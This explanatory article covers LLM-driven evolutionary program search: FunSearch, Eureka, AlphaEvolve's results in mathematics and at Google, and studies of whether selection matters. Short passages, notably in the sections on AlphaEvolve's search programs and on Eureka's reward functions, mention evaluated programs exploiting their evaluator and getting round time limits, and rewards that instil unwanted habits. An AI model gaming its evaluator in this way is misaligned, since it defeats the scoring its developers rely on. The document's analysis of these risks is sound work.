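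That gives four points, the most possible in two dimensions. Any other priority function would also have ended with four, so evolution can't improve the result in two dimensions. In three dimensions, the function that always returns zero gets 8 points, while the best cap set has 9. In eight dimensions, both that function and the invented one get 256, about half the record of 496 before FunSearch.

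### How FunSearch makes and selects functions

To produce a new function, FunSearch picks two priority functions from its population and puts them in a prompt as priority_v0 and priority_v1, with the higher-scoring one last. It then adds the first line of a third function, priority_v2, and a comment describing it as an improved version of priority_v1. A frozen model writes the rest of the function. Most of the experiments used Codey, a Google model trained on code, which wrote four continuations of each prompt.

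An evaluator runs each new function in a sandbox, a sealed environment without internet access. In the cap set runs, it discarded functions that crashed, ran for more than 30 seconds or needed more than two gigabytes of memory. The rest joined the population with their scores.

FunSearch divides its population among ten islands, which evolve separately. Every four hours it ranks the islands by their best function, empties the worst five, and restarts each with a copy of the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island. Keeping the islands separate makes it harder for one early success to fill the whole population, as can happen in EvoPrompt's genetic version. The restarts give islands that get stuck a better function to build on.

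Parents always come from the same island. FunSearch groups the island's functions into clusters that have the same score on every test input, and picks cluster i with probability

p_i = exp(s_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(s_j / T), where T = T₀ × (1 − (n mod N) / N)

Here s_i is the cluster's score and n is the number of functions the island has accumulated. The temperature T controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, T₀ was 0.1 and N was 30,000. The temperature therefore starts at 0.1, falls steadily towards zero as the island gains 30,000 functions, and then jumps back up.

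At the starting temperature of 0.1, a cluster with a lead of 0.1 points is 2.7 times as likely to be picked, rising to 7.4 times when the temperature has halved. But cap set sizes are whole numbers, so any lead is at least one point, which makes a cluster about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely to be picked even at the starting temperature. Each island in a cap set run therefore draws almost all its parent programs from its highest-scoring clusters, and much of the population's variety has to come from keeping the islands separate. Within a cluster, FunSearch favours shorter functions.

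### A record in eight dimensions

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, 16 more than the previous record. It matched the best known sizes in three to seven dimensions. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points in eight dimensions. The results in the paper took on the order of a million samples from the model.

The invented rule in the table above would take all 256 eight-dimensional points that have no zeros, which would rule out all the remaining points. The evolved function also starts with points that have no zeros, but it takes only half of them. It compares three pairs of coordinates in mirrored positions and takes the points where at least two of the pairs match. Leaving out the other 128 allows it to add 384 points that contain zeros.

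The researchers discovered this rule by reading the output. They noticed that the first 128 points to enter the set had no zeros, and looked in the code for what those points had in common. The pattern would have been much harder to spot in a bare, unordered list of 512 points.

Mathematicians are often more interested in how quickly the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. If c_n is its size in n dimensions, the growth factor per dimension, called the capacity, is

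C = sup_n c_n^(1/n)

where "sup" means the smallest number that none of these values exceeds. The capacity is at most 2.756, and every construction gives a lower bound. The 512-point set gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. That is worse than the 2.196 from a 112-point set in six dimensions that was already known, so the record did nothing for the capacity.

Better bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch also evolved priority functions for building these sets. A set in 12 dimensions raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

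The team then tried to understand the function behind it. To make the function more readable, they evolved it further with a new score that subtracted a millionth of a point for each vector that had a high priority but didn't fit in the set. The resulting function was longer, but its structure was clearer. It treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and the team confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the admissible set unchanged. They rewrote the skeleton to search only for sets with this symmetry. The smaller search space let FunSearch reach 15 and then 24 dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years.

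*X-evolve* (2025), another evolutionary search with a language model, later raised the lower bound on the capacity to 2.2203. In November 2026, Lu's *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* used a different kind of construction to prove that the capacity is above 2.2292. The 512-point set was still the record that month. Holden's *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (2026) combined two transformed copies of it with 80 more points to build a record set of 1,104 points in nine dimensions.

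### Packing bins

FunSearch was also applied to online bin packing, a practical problem in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two common rules are "first fit", which takes the first bin with enough room, and "best fit", which takes the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch evolves a function that scores every bin with enough room, and the skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest score.

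The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. The item sizes in the first two rows were spread evenly over a range, while those in the last two followed a Weibull distribution, which fits many real scheduling problems.

| Test | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 items, even spread | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| 1,000 items, even spread | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
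| 5,000 items, Weibull | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| 100,000 items, Weibull | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The evolved functions did better on large problems than on small ones, even though the search had used problems of only 120 items for the first kind and 5,000 for the second. The result was also more reliable than the cap set record. In a separate check on the Weibull problems, all ten runs beat both standard rules.

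One of the evolved functions scores a bin with room r for an item of size s as 1000 − r(r − s). For the tightest bin, it multiplies that number by s and subtracts (r − s)⁴. Suppose an item of size 30 could go into a bin with 48 units left or one with 90. Best fit would put it in the first and leave a gap of 18, which would stay empty because the smallest items have size 20. The evolved function scores the first bin at −100,896 and the second at −4,400, so the item goes into the second. If the tighter bin had 31 units left, it would score 29,069 and get the item. The function uses the tightest bin only when the fit is nearly perfect.

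### How much of the work did people do?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the excitement about these results was unwarranted. In a January 2024 review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, he pointed out that people had written the greedy algorithm and the evaluator and isolated the one function that could change. The model received two functions and produced a third, a million times, without being told what they were for. Even a system with superhuman mathematical ability would have had no opportunity to use it in that position. Davis gave 99.99% of the credit for the symmetry to Jordan Ellenberg, a cap set expert on the team.

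Davis was slightly wrong about what information the model had. The sample prompt in the paper begins "Finds large cap sets" and includes a comment saying that the function sets the priority for adding a point. The prompt leaves out the skeleton, the evaluator and the scores. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree with Davis that the model made little use of the context. They describe the model as a source of varied, valid programs that occasionally contain interesting ideas.

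To test whether those programs added much to what people had already supplied, the team replaced the model, Codey, with random edits and kept the rest of the system. They tuned the edits by hand so that the edits could, in principle, reproduce some of the best functions. Two of five runs with Codey found the whole admissible set in 15 dimensions, which has 3,003 vectors, while no run with random edits came within 240 vectors of it, even after more than 50 million programs.

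Davis obtained figures for the best run with Codey, which began 1,161 vectors short. The gap fell to 468 after only 840 calls to the model and to 75 after 88,548, but the run needed 1,732,100 calls to finish. The model's familiarity with ordinary code therefore made the search far more efficient, even if it had no understanding of cap sets.

The human contribution also mattered. When the team removed the skeleton and had the model write code that listed the vectors directly, no run found the full set. No run found it either when they removed the evolution and sampled repeatedly from the initial prompt, although later studies have tested that comparison more thoroughly. But the skeleton was about as simple as it could be, and Davis was surprised that the team hadn't tried a more sophisticated one. This makes it harder to argue that the set-up already contained the answer.

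Ellenberg's help contributed only to the bounds of 2.2194 and 2.2202, which came from the narrowed search. FunSearch had already found the 512-point set and the bound of 2.2184 without it. The symmetry was also already in FunSearch's output. Fewer than 1% of full admissible sets in 12 dimensions have this symmetry, yet three of the five runs found a full set, and each of those three found a symmetrical one. A person had to recognise the symmetry, but the search strongly tended to produce it, probably because a regular object is easier to describe with a short program than an irregular one. In Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), *FunSearch*, Ellenberg said of the programs, "When I study them, I learn something".

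Davis also expected FunSearch to remain a niche tool. Davis and the FunSearch team both note that it needs a fast evaluator, a score that rewards partial progress, and a part of the program that can evolve separately. These requirements rule out many problems, but fewer than Davis implied. By December 2024 Google DeepMind had used the method in programming contests that ask for the best approximate solution. People wrote the backbone of each program, a model evolved the function that guided it, and the results could beat those of the top percentile of competitors. AlphaEvolve, which *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) describes as a substantial enhancement of FunSearch, relaxes some of these requirements.

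### A function with nothing to pursue

The programs FunSearch evolves are so narrow that it is easy to tell whether they could have goals. A priority function takes a list of numbers and returns one number. In eight dimensions the skeleton calls it 6,561 times, once for each point, and it needs no memory of earlier calls. It chooses no actions and does nothing between calls. Researchers cannot test it for a persistent goal, because it follows no route that they could block and has no behaviour that could carry over to another task.

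A Python function could try to connect to the internet or fill the computer's memory, and the sandbox is there partly to prevent this. But selection gave such code no advantage, because a network connection adds no points to a cap set, and a function that uses too much memory gets no score.

Useless code can still survive, as useless sentences do in evolved prompts. The preference for short functions discourages it, but the researchers still had to delete unused lines from some functions before publishing them. They could do so safely because short functions are easy to read and test.

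The language model is the only part of the system with broad knowledge, but it is frozen, so selection doesn't act on it.

### Eureka evolves what a robot learns to do

Evolved functions can have more influence when they help train an agent. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores what an agent does, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total score. An agent rewarded only for completing the whole task may rarely get any feedback, so engineers add rewards for partial progress, usually by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to evolve these reward functions for simulated robots.

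GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, and writes 16 reward functions. Eureka uses each one to train a policy, the neural network that turns a robot's observations into movements. It then measures how well each policy does the actual task. The reward function that produced the best policy becomes the parent of the next 16. Each run had five rounds and each task had five runs, so a task could involve 400 reward functions.

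The prompt for the next round also reports how each part of the reward changed during training. For a hand that has to turn an object, the parts might be a reward for getting close to the target angle, another for keeping the fingertips near the object, and a penalty for spinning it too fast. The report helps GPT-4 work out which part to change. When Ma and colleagues gave it only the task score, the average result on nine standard tasks fell by 28.6%.

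Eureka wrote reward functions for 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, including four-legged robots, a quadcopter and pairs of hands. Its reward functions did better than ones written by experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Two rounds of 16 reward functions also did better than 32 first attempts. In a harder test, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen continuously. It first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then trained on the sequence of positions that made up the spin. A hand that trained on the full task from the start couldn't complete a single cycle.

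Many of the evolved rewards had little in common with the experts' versions. The correlation between the two tended to be lower on harder tasks, and in a few cases it was negative even though the evolved reward worked much better. Engineers can read the code of such a reward but may not be able to tell from it whether the robot will behave well.

Eureka still selects short functions without memory or actions, but it uses them as rewards to train a policy, which is an agent. Each evolved function specifies a goal that the policy may or may not acquire in training. Once training ends, the policy no longer receives the reward and keeps only the behavior it learned.

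This gives evolution an indirect way to shape what an agent pursues. Eureka's evaluator scores only the policy's performance. Suppose a reward function gave extra points for grabbing every object within reach, and this happened to help a robot learn to tidy a table. The reward function would score well and could become the parent of the next generation, and the robot might keep grabbing things it should leave alone. Nothing like this appears in Eureka's results. Its policies learned specific physical skills in simulations with no money, permissions or computing power to collect, so they are weak evidence about whether a more capable agent would acquire such habits.

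Eureka shows that a task score can miss things people care about. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and wrote comments that replaced the automatic report. The resulting humanoid was slightly slower than the one evolved for the task score, but its gait was safer and more stable. A large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred the slower one.

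## AlphaEvolve and the evolution of whole code files

FunSearch could change only one short function, which people first had to isolate from the rest of a program. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which can change several parts of a program at once, in any programming language. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) compare the two systems in *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python, used millions of samples from a small model, and needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve evolves up to hundreds of lines. Thousands of samples can be enough for it, because its models are stronger and get more information in each prompt. With fewer programs to test, it can use hours of computing on each one.

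### How a file changes

The user supplies a working program, even if it performs poorly, and a function called "evaluate" that runs it and returns one or more scores. Comments mark the start and end of each block of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays as the user wrote it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) states that AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function.

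Novikov and colleagues illustrate one round with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. AlphaEvolve picks a parent and some other high-scoring programs from its database, then puts their code and scores into a prompt with an instruction to suggest a new idea for improving the parent. In the example, the parent classifies 86.2% of images correctly and an earlier program 79.6%. Users can add equations, advice or whole research papers to the prompt, and AlphaEvolve can vary the wording at random so that the language model's answers vary too.

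The model replies with a short explanation and a list of edits. Each edit contains a piece of the existing code and the piece that should replace it. The first piece has to match the file exactly, so that AlphaEvolve can find the right place without the model retyping hundreds of lines. In the illustration, one edit increases the number of blocks in the network from three to six, and another changes the training method. For very short programs, users can ask for a complete rewrite instead.

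AlphaEvolve originally used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash, the faster model, made most of the suggestions, and Pro occasionally made better ones.

Fully testing every child would waste a lot of computing, so users can arrange the tests in a cascade, from easy to hard. A child takes the next test only if it did well enough on the earlier ones. Suppose a run produces 1,000 children, a quick test takes a minute, and the full test takes ten hours. If 50 children pass the quick test, the cascade uses about 517 hours of computing instead of 10,000. But the cascade also discards any program that does badly on easy cases and would have done well on hard ones.

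Some qualities, such as simplicity, are hard to measure with code. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade them, and either add the grade to the other scores or discard programs that fall short.

### The program database

AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from two methods that keep a population varied. One is the use of separate islands, as in FunSearch. The other is MAP-Elites, which Lehman and colleagues used to keep the best walking robot of each build.

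MAP-Elites could sort programs into cells by length instead of build. Suppose the best short program scores 40, the best medium one 70 and the best long one 90. A new short program that scores 55 replaces the old short one, even though it would rank near the bottom overall. If a later edit adds a few lines and produces a medium program that scores 95, that program takes the medium cell and becomes the best in the database. A search that kept only the top scorer would have discarded the short program it came from. Length is an invented example, and Novikov and colleagues give no formula comparable to FunSearch's for choosing parents.

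Using several scores also helps preserve variety. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved the result even when they cared about only one score. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to work in different ways, so a prompt that includes several of them gives the model more approaches to draw on.

AlphaEvolve also evolves part of its own prompts. In an extra step, a language model suggests instructions and background for the main prompt, and these suggestions evolve in a separate database. They play much the same role as PromptBreeder's mutation-prompts. DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve an agent, but selection acts only on these suggestions and on the programs in the program database, and the rest of AlphaEvolve stays the same.

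### Removing one part at a time

Novikov and colleagues removed five parts of AlphaEvolve, one at a time, to find out which mattered. They tested all five removals on the search for faster matrix multiplication and repeated two of them on a geometry problem about touching spheres.

| Part removed | What the search did instead | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both |
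| Context | Left information about the problem out of the prompt | Both |
| Evolved prompts | Used only the prompts people had written | Matrices |
| Whole-file evolution | Evolved only the loss function, which measures the error | Matrices |
| Strong models | Used a single small model | Matrices |

Every removal made the results clearly worse for the same amount of compute. The evidence is limited to averages over three runs on problems that DeepMind chose. The baseline without evolution is also weak, because the model never saw any of its own improvements. Other groups have since measured the effect of selection against stronger baselines.

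### A program that searches for a way to multiply

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes eight multiplications by the usual method. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the usual method. Additions matter less because the entries can themselves be large matrices, which take much less computation to add than to multiply.

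A method of this kind is a sum of r terms:

AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + L₂(A)R₂(B)P₂ + … + L_r(A)R_r(B)P_r

Each L(A) is a weighted sum of the entries of A, and each R(B) is a weighted sum of the entries of B. Their product is a single number, and the matrix P gives that number's weight in each entry of the answer. Each term needs one multiplication, so r is the total number of multiplications. For 4×4 matrices, each term has 48 weights, 16 for each of its three parts. A method with 48 terms therefore has 2,304 weights, which must satisfy 4,096 equations exactly.

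AlphaEvolve evolved a program that looks for these weights, rather than writing them down itself. The starting program used gradient descent, which begins with random weights, measures how far the sum is from the true product, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each new version of the program from several random starts and on several matrix sizes. It rounded the weights to the nearest whole or half number to make sure the solutions were exact. A program's score depended on the smallest number of terms it reached for each size and on how many of the starts reached that number.

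The successful program was 15 mutations away from the starting one. One change added a penalty for weights that were far from integers or half-integers, and made it stronger as the search went on. Others helped the search explore by adding random noise or occasionally replacing some weights with random values. The program found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve improved the best known results for 14 matrix sizes, though for 3×3 it only matched the known 23 multiplications.

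### What happened to the record of 48

A post on a mathematics software forum, MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, pointed out that a 1968 method by Shmuel Winograd already multiplied 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Winograd's trick replaces two multiplications with one new one and two that other parts of the calculation can reuse:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

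Here the x's come from a row of the first matrix and the y's from a column of the second. Each of the 16 entries in the answer needs two products of the new kind, which makes 32. The products of x's are the same for every entry in a row, so the four rows need eight of them. Similarly, the four columns need eight products of y's. The total is 48.

But the formula works only if y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂. This holds for numbers but generally not for matrices, so AlphaEvolve's method works on a matrix whose entries are blocks and Winograd's does not. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed, but explain that nobody could apply them repeatedly to larger matrices. The saving grows with each repetition. A single level of 4×4 blocks saves 2%, while a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns allows five levels, and 48⁵ is about 10% less than 49⁵.

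Other researchers soon converted the method into an equivalent one that uses only rational numbers (fractions and whole numbers). Dumas (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, then gave a version with smaller errors. Nobody has yet published a method with 47 multiplications. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists this as an unsolved problem and notes that few people believe 48 is the minimum. Abhinav Agarwal (2026), an independent researcher, studied one of the rational 48-term methods in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*. He proved that any shorter method would have to replace at least 13 of its 48 terms, so small repairs to the known method may not be enough.

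### Evolved search algorithms

The matrix result is typical of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics. The program that AlphaEvolve evolves is often itself a search algorithm, with a time limit and an objective that people have fixed.

A language model takes much longer to write a program than a computer takes to test a single arrangement of points or numbers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) describes a solution called search mode. Each program gets the best object found so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, to search for a better one. It is scored on the best object it produces in that time. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects.

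One problem AlphaEvolve worked on was fitting as many spheres of equal size as possible around a central one, so that all of them touch it and none overlap. In 11 dimensions the previous best arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. In problems like this, programs that explore widely tend to do best at first, when large improvements are still easy to find. Later, the best programs make small adjustments to an arrangement that is already good. Several different programs often contribute to the final arrangement, each starting where an earlier one stopped.

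These programs come closer to being agents than FunSearch's priority functions did. They measure the state of their own search, change something and measure again, possibly millions of times. But they can only change a list of numbers or a similar object. The objective comes from the evaluator, the search ends with the time limit, and a program tuned to improve sphere arrangements does not keep arranging spheres when run on another problem. Computing time is the one resource such a program could use more of, because a longer search would usually find a better object. A program that got round its time limit could therefore score higher. That would be an evaluator exploit, and AlphaEvolve's programs have found some of those.

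### More than a hundred trials in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%. Many of the answers it matched were probably already the best possible. Most of the discoveries came on problems suggested by Tao and Gómez-Serrano, who also advised on how to present the problems. The percentages therefore measure AlphaEvolve's performance on problems that experts think suitable for it.

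*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* covers 67 problems, including some from the earlier work, and reports the failures too. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known results in most cases and improved several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. On one fairly simple problem in analysis, Georgiev and colleagues beat the published record for a few dollars by calling a cheap model many times. It needed about twice as many calls as an expensive model, but each output token (a fragment of text) cost about a thirtieth as much. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. Using only expensive models was sometimes worse than using a mixture, perhaps because the cheap model's odd suggestions added variety.

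Search mode produces an object and usually little explanation. To find general rules, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that would work for every size of a problem, and scored it on many sizes at once. One of these problems takes place in a grid whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1 and wrap around, where p is a prime number. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For three dimensions and primes that are one more than a multiple of four, AlphaEvolve found a rule that gives a set of this size:

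p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

When p is 5, that comes to 53 of the grid's 125 points. The two largest terms were already known, and the new rule improved only on the remainder. Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, proved that AlphaEvolve's rule was correct, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer could check. The same process failed in four dimensions, where the proof involved more advanced mathematics and the team had to check it by hand.

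The user's knowledge made a large difference. In a related problem, AlphaEvolve had to leave out as many points as possible from a two-dimensional grid of q² points, where q is the square of a prime. Its first attempts left out about q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that mathematicians already knew that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible. It immediately found constructions that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually reached the known result. The team concludes that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody has had time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for a problem that needs a deep new idea.

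AlphaEvolve searches for examples rather than proving general statements, but an example can sometimes be the missing part of a general proof. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes one such example, from the problem of dividing a network into k groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Existing proofs of how hard it is to find good approximate answers depend on small networks called gadgets, which people usually design by hand. AlphaEvolve found better and far more complicated gadgets, which yielded new theorems when put into the existing proofs.

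### One job and two machines

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign each job to a machine. A job needs both processor cores and memory. If a machine runs out of one, whatever is left of the other goes to waste until a job finishes. Engineers call this leftover capacity a stranded resource.

AlphaEvolve evolved a function that ranks the machines able to take a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free cores that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The published function is

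score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the machine with the highest score is preferred. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, and two machines have room for it:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 8 cores, 32 GB | 5 cores, 64 GB |
| c | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| m | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| m/c | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| c/m | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| Score | −3.00 | −4.56 |
| Free after the job | 4 cores, 16 GB | 1 core, 48 GB |

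Machine A gets the job. It could take a second job of the same kind afterwards, whereas machine B would have a single core left and 48 gigabytes of memory that few jobs could use. The two ratios affect the score most. They add up to 2 when the job would use equal shares of cores and memory, and grow without limit as the shares move apart. The other two terms favour machines with more room. A third machine with 16 free cores and 64 gigabytes would score −2.5 and get the job ahead of machine A, whereas under the standard "best fit" rule for packing bins the job would go to machine A.

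The search started from the function Google was already using and tested candidates in a simulator based on past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best candidate on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google introduced it in all its data centres. The new function recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The risk of a serious mistake was low, because Borg had already excluded any machine that could not run the job.

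DeepMind had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the same decisions. The evolved function performed better, and the team also chose it because engineers can understand it, debug it, predict its behavior and deploy it easily. Anyone can do the calculation in the table by hand. With a neural network, the rule would be spread over many weights, and engineers would have to infer it from the network's decisions.

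The advantage shrinks as the programs grow. Bäuerle and colleagues watched 11 mathematicians run more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. A single experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, and nobody reads them all. The mathematicians used a dashboard that showed the scores, the family tree of programs and pictures of the results.

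The scheduling function saves 0.7% of Google's computing power, which Google can use for other jobs. The function gets none of it and, like FunSearch's priority functions, keeps nothing between decisions. Although it directs a huge amount of computing power, the function would be the same if Google gave the savings to somebody else.

### Gemini and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the models it relies on. Training a large model consists mainly of multiplying large matrices, and specialised programs called kernels divide each multiplication into tiles that suit the chip. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the hardware. Engineers had written the rules for choosing it themselves, which could take months.

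AlphaEvolve evolved a new rule in days, using the kernel's running time on Google's chips as the score. The team collected matrix shapes from real use, evolved the rule on half of them and tested it on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had been taking up about a twentieth of the training time. The rule changed only the tile sizes, so it could not introduce errors into the multiplication.

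AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming chip, although other design software found the same saving independently. It also achieved a 32% speedup in kernel code for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each part of a text to the others.

Gemini proposed edits that made later versions of Gemini quicker to train. This is a slow form of self-improvement that depends on people at every stage. The models stayed frozen during the search, which scored edits only on the kernel's running time and gave no credit for benefiting Gemini. Engineers decided to install the new rule, and Google decides how to use the time it saves. In 2025 Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle took months.

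They also suggested a more direct connection, training future models to produce straight away what AlphaEvolve now finds by searching. Selection would then affect a model's weights as well as the code in a database. What the model learned would still depend on which programs had scored well.

### From research project to product

In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May of that year, the company described the system as a core part of its infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next generation of chips. The update also lists results from other fields:

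| Where | Result |
|---|---|
| Spanner, a Google database | 20% less data written to storage per request |
| DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Electricity grids | A neural network found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Google's Willow quantum chip | Circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones |
| Klarna, a payments company | A large model trained twice as fast |
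| FM Logistic, a delivery company | 10.4% more efficient routes |

In several of these cases, the evolved code improved another AI model. Selecting programs is now an ordinary way to develop neural networks, even when users would not recognise any evolved code in the finished product.

AlphaEvolve entered private preview for customers in December 2025 and became available to all Google Cloud customers in July 2026. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, describes an arrangement much like the original design. The customer provides a working algorithm and a goal, and gets back improved code that people can read. Each new customer brings a new evaluator, so what AlphaEvolve selects for now depends on what thousands of other organisations might choose to measure.

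### Beside other AI mathematics

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω operations, so for very large matrices a smaller exponent ω means a faster method. Applying AlphaEvolve's 48-term method repeatedly gives an exponent of about 2.79, slightly better than the 2.81 from Strassen's. By 2025, however, theorists had already proved a bound of 2.371339 by other means, so the 48-term method could not improve it.

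That bound came from the laser method, a technique that turns the question into a numerical optimisation problem. Any valid solution gives an upper limit on ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) rewrote the problem so that they could solve it with about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000. Their own gradient descent program lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved that program, which increased the total reduction to 0.000162 and brought the bound to 2.371177. About 40% of the reduction came from the evolved changes.

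This record lasted about two months. In October 2026, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the bound to 2.37115924 by refining the same approach further. That month OpenAI also published an AI-produced proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This lowered the bound by about 0.12, almost two thousand times as much as AlphaEvolve had lowered it in August. The proof starts from identities for multiplying polynomials instead of the identity behind the recent laser-method records. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon reached the same bound with an explicit algorithm.

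The comparison fits what Georgiev and colleagues had written a year earlier. AlphaEvolve was useful once people had reduced the question to a number that a program could lower step by step. A different starting point made that number largely irrelevant, and no score within the old optimisation problem would have led the search to that starting point.

Evolutionary search has remained useful where a good evaluator exists. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues from Harvard and Anthropic (2026) used language models to propose circuits for quantum computers and an independent evaluator to verify and score them. On seven of eight tasks, the evolved circuits needed fewer qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and fewer of a particularly resource-intensive kind of operation. On the eighth, the search found a new design for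 a step in modular arithmetic.

Ordinary computers can run only small or restricted quantum programs, which limits any evaluator that works by testing. A Google DeepMind project from November 2026 avoids this limit by using proofs. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes teams of language-model agents that write quantum programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and prove both that a program is correct and what resources it needs to run. The agents share results through wikis and discuss ideas at organised conferences. Their programs improved on earlier ones by a factor of 290 in quantum arithmetic and 11 in a simulation relevant to fusion energy. The evaluator in such a system no longer needs to run the program, and agents that keep notes and read one another's now propose the improvements, where earlier systems used single calls to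 a frozen model.

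## How much the selection contributes

Evolution may contribute little to the good programs that an evolutionary search finds. The language model might have written something just as good in one attempt, or in the best of a thousand independent attempts. AlphaEvolve did worse when its developers removed evolution, but they tested this on only two problems. Other researchers have since made the comparison on many more problems, and some found little difference.

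Selection should matter when a good program needs several changes that the model is unlikely to get right all at once. Suppose it needs six, and the model gets each one right in one attempt out of 17. If the model starts afresh every time, it needs about 24 million attempts on average to get all six right together. If the search keeps each improvement and builds on it, about 100 attempts are enough. But this works only if each change raises the score by itself. And if the model can already write the whole program in one attempt out of 50, selection adds little.

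### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared evolution with two much simpler methods, neither of which picks parents by score. Independent sampling asks the model for a program many times and keeps the best one. Sequential conditioned sampling asks for 20 programs, then puts three of them in the prompt with their scores and asks for 20 more. It chooses the three at random from those that ran without an error, and starts over after ten rounds.

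The evolutionary system in the comparison was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program similar to AlphaEvolve. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on, and all used Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the sequential method did so on six. The sequential method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with a much smaller budget.

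Both baselines did badly on the problem of touching spheres in 11 dimensions, reaching 438 spheres compared with AlphaEvolve's 593, but ShinkaEvolve reached only 402. The sequential method also involves some implicit selection, because the model is given the scores and can build on the better programs. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because the runs were expensive.

In programming contests, where each method could write 50 programs, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems. In machine learning competitions, the sequential method beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, in six of ten, while independent sampling beat it in only two. Seeing earlier programs clearly helped in these competitions, even though the sequential method did not select them by score.

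How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched that value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search could use functions with eight terms instead of four. All three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of 26 circles in a square in all three runs with an expert's advice, but in only one of three without it.

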